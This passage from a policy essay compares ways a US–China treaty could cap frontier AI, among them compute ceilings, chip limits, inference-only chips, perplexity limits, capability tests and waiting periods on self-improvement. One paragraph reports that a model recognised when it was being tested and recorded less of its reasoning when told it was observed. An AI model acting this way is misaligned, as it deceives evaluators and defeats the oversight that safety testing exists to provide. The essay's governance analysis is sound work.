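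The signatories could appoint a council of experts to make that judgement. They might ask it to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, or to decide whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, like the prize problems in mathematics. Finke expects some governments to resist asking for the broader estimate, because the council might weigh unemployment, misuse and loss of control differently than they do.

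Governments could also use a test in which paid testers try to make a model produce harmful output. In one trial that Finke describes, nobody succeeded on all ten test cases in about 3,000 hours. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If governments had raised the compute limit because of the first result, they would have raised it too soon.

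A long period without serious AI accidents would be easier to observe, but it would be weak evidence about larger models that nobody has yet been allowed to train. Finke also points out that someone who wanted to keep the limit in place could deliberately cause incidents.

Under Finke's plan, the new organisation would propose the conditions, but both parties would need to agree to them, so Washington and Beijing could each veto any increase. Better algorithms would still loosen the limit without any certification. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year for two years and the governments then raised the ceiling tenfold, developers could use 90 times the effective compute that the treaty allowed at signing.

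The two governments could instead let the ceiling fall by default and have each certificate cancel the next cut. If the cuts kept pace with algorithmic progress, capability would rise only after both governments had accepted that the safeguards were good enough, and a deadlock would lower the ceiling. But a government that kept refusing certificates could push the ceiling down to a level at which neither side could verify compliance.

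## Limits on other quantities

If a ceiling on training compute has to fall until nobody can police it, the United States and China might do better to limit something else. They could limit chips, the share of computing power that companies use for research, how well a model predicts text, what it can do in tests, or how soon it may be used to help build its successor. The hardware limits come mostly from plans for international agreements. Most of the others come from proposals for American law or industry standards, where a regulator or an auditor could settle doubtful cases.

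### Limits on chips and clusters

A treaty could cap how fast a developer's chips can work without limiting how long training lasts. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two of MIRI's leaders, combines such a cap with a training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Owners would have 120 days to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to a declared, monitored site. Chips would count as a cluster if they share a building, exchange more than 25 gigabits per second or work on a job together. The drafters note that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and that individuals rarely own that many.

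Inspectors can count chips without deciding whether compute used for synthetic data or discarded experiments belongs in a training total, so the two sides would have less to argue about. But a rival can't see a breach from outside, because a room with 20 chips looks like any other room. A fixed chip limit would also allow more capable models as algorithms improve. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their rated speed perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If algorithmic efficiency triples annually, a run of that size about 18 months after signing would match a 10^24 FLOP run at the time of signing.

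In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes a much higher speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s for inference, alongside a training ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. The speed limit equals the combined rated speed of about 100,000 H100s. Satellites could find a cluster of that size, and the cap would restrict how fast a finished system can run, which no training ceiling does. The restriction would be loose, though, because such a cluster at full speed could generate about 120 million tokens a second with Llama 3.1 405B. Several clusters could also pass work to one another, and the two governments might disagree about whether those clusters formed one system.

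Chipmakers could instead build the limit into the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests restricting how quickly chips can exchange data, so that nobody can join them into a large training cluster. The United States might be willing to sell such chips to countries it wouldn't trust with ordinary ones. Low-communication training would weaken this restriction but not remove it, since each group of chips still needs fast internal links to train a large model.

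### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on stopping frontier training by changing which chips are made. Two of them explain the plan in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Chipmakers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Governments would register existing training-capable chips, check that nobody was training on them, and phase them out as replacements arrived. Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, think such a pause could last a decade or more (*Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*).

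The plan has the best focal point of any proposal here because it permits zero new training-capable chips. Schelling's "no gas" worked for the same reason.

New chips are also fairly easy to watch. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and it needs 20 trucks and three cargo planes to deliver one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes how inspectors could visit chip factories to confirm that they make only authorised designs. Satellite images and electricity data could show whether a factory required to close had done so. *The Closing Window* recommends keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept such checks.

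The two countries would find it harder to agree on which chips count as inference-only. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that suitable chips would take one to four years to develop, and warned that people could adapt some existing inference chips for training without much effort. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction less clear, because a flexible inference chip could generate all of the model's attempts, and generating them took most of the compute for INTELLECT-2.

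A stricter design fixes one model permanently in the chip. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the Toronto company Taalas has done this with Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a fiftieth the size of the 405B version. Taalas claims very high speeds, which nobody had independently tested when the article appeared. Even this chip has some memory for adapters, small sets of extra parameters that fine-tune the model, so its owner could still load improvements trained elsewhere. Eichengreen and colleagues point out that companies have had little reason to buy such chips, because a better model soon appears, but that a pause would remove this drawback.

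The plan's main weakness is the chips that already exist. Fithian told Nautilus that cheating would have to be enormous to matter, since training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. At the speed of H100s, those chips would have performed about 4 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly as much as training Grok 4 took, and newer chips would have performed more.

But better algorithms would let a cheater do the same training with fewer chips. If efficiency tripled each year, 10,000 H100s would be enough after about two years, and satellites might miss a site of that size. After ten years, two chips would be enough, or about 900 if efficiency grew 1.6-fold a year, the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress. Progress might be slower still during a pause, and hidden chips would wear out. Even so, a ten-year pause seems to require finding nearly all the old chips early.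 In their Mint article, the researchers acknowledge that the pause might not last without a thorough census, and that more efficient training would make cheating easier to hide.

Registered chips would also need monitoring until their owners retired them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists three ways to make sure that chips supposedly running inference aren't training a model, such as wiping their memory every few minutes. Its author knew of no prototype of any of them that met the necessary standard.

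### How companies divide their compute

The AI Futures Project would let companies keep their chips but restrict what they use them for. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (August 2026) suggested that American companies devote at least 70% of their compute to inference for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research whose code and results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including training better models in private. Auditors with extensive access would check the shares, and the government would adjust them according to how quickly models were improving.

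The publication rule is clever because auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research. A company that called capabilities research "safety" would have to publish the results, so its competitors would get them for free. A foreign government could read them too, but it wouldn't learn from them what the company was doing with the rest of its chips.

A share also doesn't limit the size of a training run. A company with a million H100s could use 5% of them to perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, more than Grok 4 took. With the same share, it could do twice as much research if it bought twice as many chips. If both countries accepted equal shares, the United States would keep its advantage in hardware, which would probably give Beijing another reason to object.

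The simplest version of this proposal is a temporary pause during which companies must use all their compute for outside customers. A limit of 100% stands out much more than one of 70%, and any private training would breach it, but the two governments would still have to decide who counts as an outside customer. For example, a company might sell inference to a partner that used it to generate training data.

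It isn't clear how well a rival could check any of these shares. The United Nations brief lists the division of compute between training and inference among the things governments can verify now or soon, but no prototypes exist of tools for checking inference. Without such tools, the rival would have to rely on inspectors inside the companies.

### A limit on how well a model predicts

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed a limit based on how well a model predicts text. Before each token of a text, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

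log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its loss on them is about 0.77. A perfect predictor would score 0, so lower is better. Developers measure loss on held-out text, which the model didn't see in training.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on its own internal code. The percentages below are e^(−log-perplexity), assuming the usual natural logarithms. This is a kind of average probability that the model gave to the correct token.

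| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability | Abilities that Pachocki links to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New abilities that he can't predict |

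He wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will exceed until they have met a specific safety milestone, such as finding a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's reasoning. They would then set the next limit, and so on. He doesn't say what the first limit should be. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, supported the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people but didn't give a number either. Altman described the limits as a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

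A perplexity limit would partly account for algorithmic progress, which undermines a compute ceiling over time. If a better algorithm gets more from 10^26 operations, perplexity falls faster and the developer reaches the limit sooner. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a reply in which a METR staff member makes this argument and calls perplexity much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress comes from efficiency. Perplexity is also more practical than most capability tests because it falls along a fairly smooth curve, so a developer can forecast it before a run and stop the run at the limit.

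One of Pachocki's four reasons for caution is that laboratories use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, which makes their scores hard to compare. Mowshowitz adds that they divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well but one divides it into 10% fewer tokens, that model's error per token is higher. It would score about 0.84 where the other scores 0.76, putting them on opposite sides of a limit at 0.8. Measuring error per character would remove the problem of differing tokens. Pachocki expects that laboratories can find ways to compare their models if they are open with each other, and Mowshowitz would be content at first to follow each company's own trend.

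Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which scores, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point in his reply. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where danger begins, as is a compute limit at 10^26.

Perplexity also misses improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although post-training and longer reasoning made the models far more capable. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve may partly reflect how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible because OpenAI used little held-out data.

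Finally, no model can reach a score of zero, because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If the lowest is 0.6, going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.3, the same step removes only a fifth. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the lowest possible score, so a limit set near that score would have to be very precise.

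A state near the limit would want its model to score badly, whereas companies normally want to score well. It could easily worsen the score by making the model's predictions slightly less confident than they should be, which would raise its perplexity without removing any of its knowledge. To check the score, a rival would need access to the real model and a test text that both sides trusted. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, notes that outsiders can't currently verify even OpenAI's published figures.

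### Limits based on dangerous abilities

Governments could limit dangerous abilities directly instead of limiting a proxy such as training compute. In 2023, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI described such a plan in Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?*. Developers would run specific tests for dangerous abilities, and if one company's model failed, every frontier developer would pause. An outside auditor could include this duty in its contracts with the companies until governments were ready to enforce it.

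AI companies have since adopted "if-then commitments", which say what they will do if a model shows a certain ability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepts that these are often vague and poorly justified, but defends them as early drafts that companies can improve through use. That is reasonable for a company, but two rivals would each be tempted to interpret a vague limit in their own favour, and neither could revise it alone.

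Test results also come too late to prevent a dangerous model from being built. By the time anyone can test it, its owner can use it, and spies can steal it. A government whose model failed a safety test would have to give up a valuable weapon it had already built, and by reporting the failure, it would reveal to its rival that the weapon was possible.

Results also depend on the tester. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a model may fail only because the tester used poor methods or too little compute. Some of the agents that AISI tested needed very large token budgets to succeed, so a tester with a smaller budget would have called the same model safer. American and Chinese testers could reach different conclusions about the same model even if both were honest.

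Some models can now tell when somebody is testing them. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra recognised tests around half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If these testers couldn't reach a conclusion with the developer's cooperation, a foreign government with less access would probably do no better.

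Lifland and colleagues suggest eventually limiting risk itself, perhaps by requiring companies to keep existential risk below 1% a month. This would limit the right quantity, but assessors would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Even with full compliance, the risk could be about 11% a year. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best system if the assessments are done well, but admit that its subjectivity makes it vulnerable to incompetent or malicious governments.

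### Waiting periods

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines American legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI improving itself. He recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait.

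A wait delays research by less than its full length, because the company can keep working with its older model. Suppose the company can build its next model in 120 days with the newest model's help, but works half as fast with the older one. If it must wait w days before using the newest model, building the next one takes 120 + w/2 days.

| Wait | Time to build the next model | Most generations a year in which each model helps build the next |
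|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 127 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 150 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 165 days | 4 |

The last column matters more if AI starts to improve itself quickly. A 90-day wait would allow no more than about four rounds of self-improvement a year, however good the algorithms become. Lifland and colleagues suggest a much stricter rule that would let companies use a model for AI research only when it is perhaps nine months old.

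Sixty and ninety days are round numbers, so two governments could probably agree on one of them. They might disagree about when the waiting period starts, since a developer can keep training a model and use an unfinished version in the meantime. They would also have to decide how developers may use a model during the wait. Anthropic's rule exempts research on alignment, security and safety, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself what belongs in those categories. It adds that nobody outside the company can tell whether it waited.

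A rival would have the same problem, because outsiders can't see when a company starts using a new model in its own laboratory. Embedded inspectors could look for this, but Mowshowitz says the companies haven't given their current evaluators the full access they promised. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that in September Amodei ranked a speed limit on self-improvement as harder to agree on with China than either a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses or a system of testing before release.

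### Visibility against relevance

The quantities a rival can see most easily, such as new chips and large clusters, are poor measures of danger. Capability tests measure it much better, but a rival can't run them without access to the model. A production ban best meets the first three conditions, but only for chips that factories haven't made yet.

| What the treaty limits | Could both settle on a number? | Would both count alike? | Could a rival see a breach? | Would the limit keep its meaning? |
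|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Probably a power of ten | Within about a factor of two | Large single-site runs; smaller or split ones only with chip tracking | No, better algorithms and inference erode it |
| Chips per unmonitored site | Perhaps 16 | Mostly | Rarely from outside | No, each chip achieves more every year |
| Speed of a cluster | Perhaps 10^20 FLOP/s | Yes, unless sites work together | Yes, for large clusters | No, for the same reason |
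| Production of training-capable chips | Yes, zero | Once they agree on permitted designs | New chips, yes; hidden old ones, no | For some years, if old chips disappear |
| Share of compute for research | 100% inference stands out; 70% doesn't | Disputes over who is a customer | Only from inside | Partly, but more chips mean more research |
| Log-perplexity | Only after choosing a common test | Not yet | Only with the real model | For pretraining, but not for later gains |
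| Dangerous abilities | No single number | Depends on the tester | Only with the model, after training | Yes, if the tests work |
| Wait before a model helps build the next | Probably 60 or 90 days | Disputes over safety research | Only from inside | Fairly well, as a brake on self-improvement |
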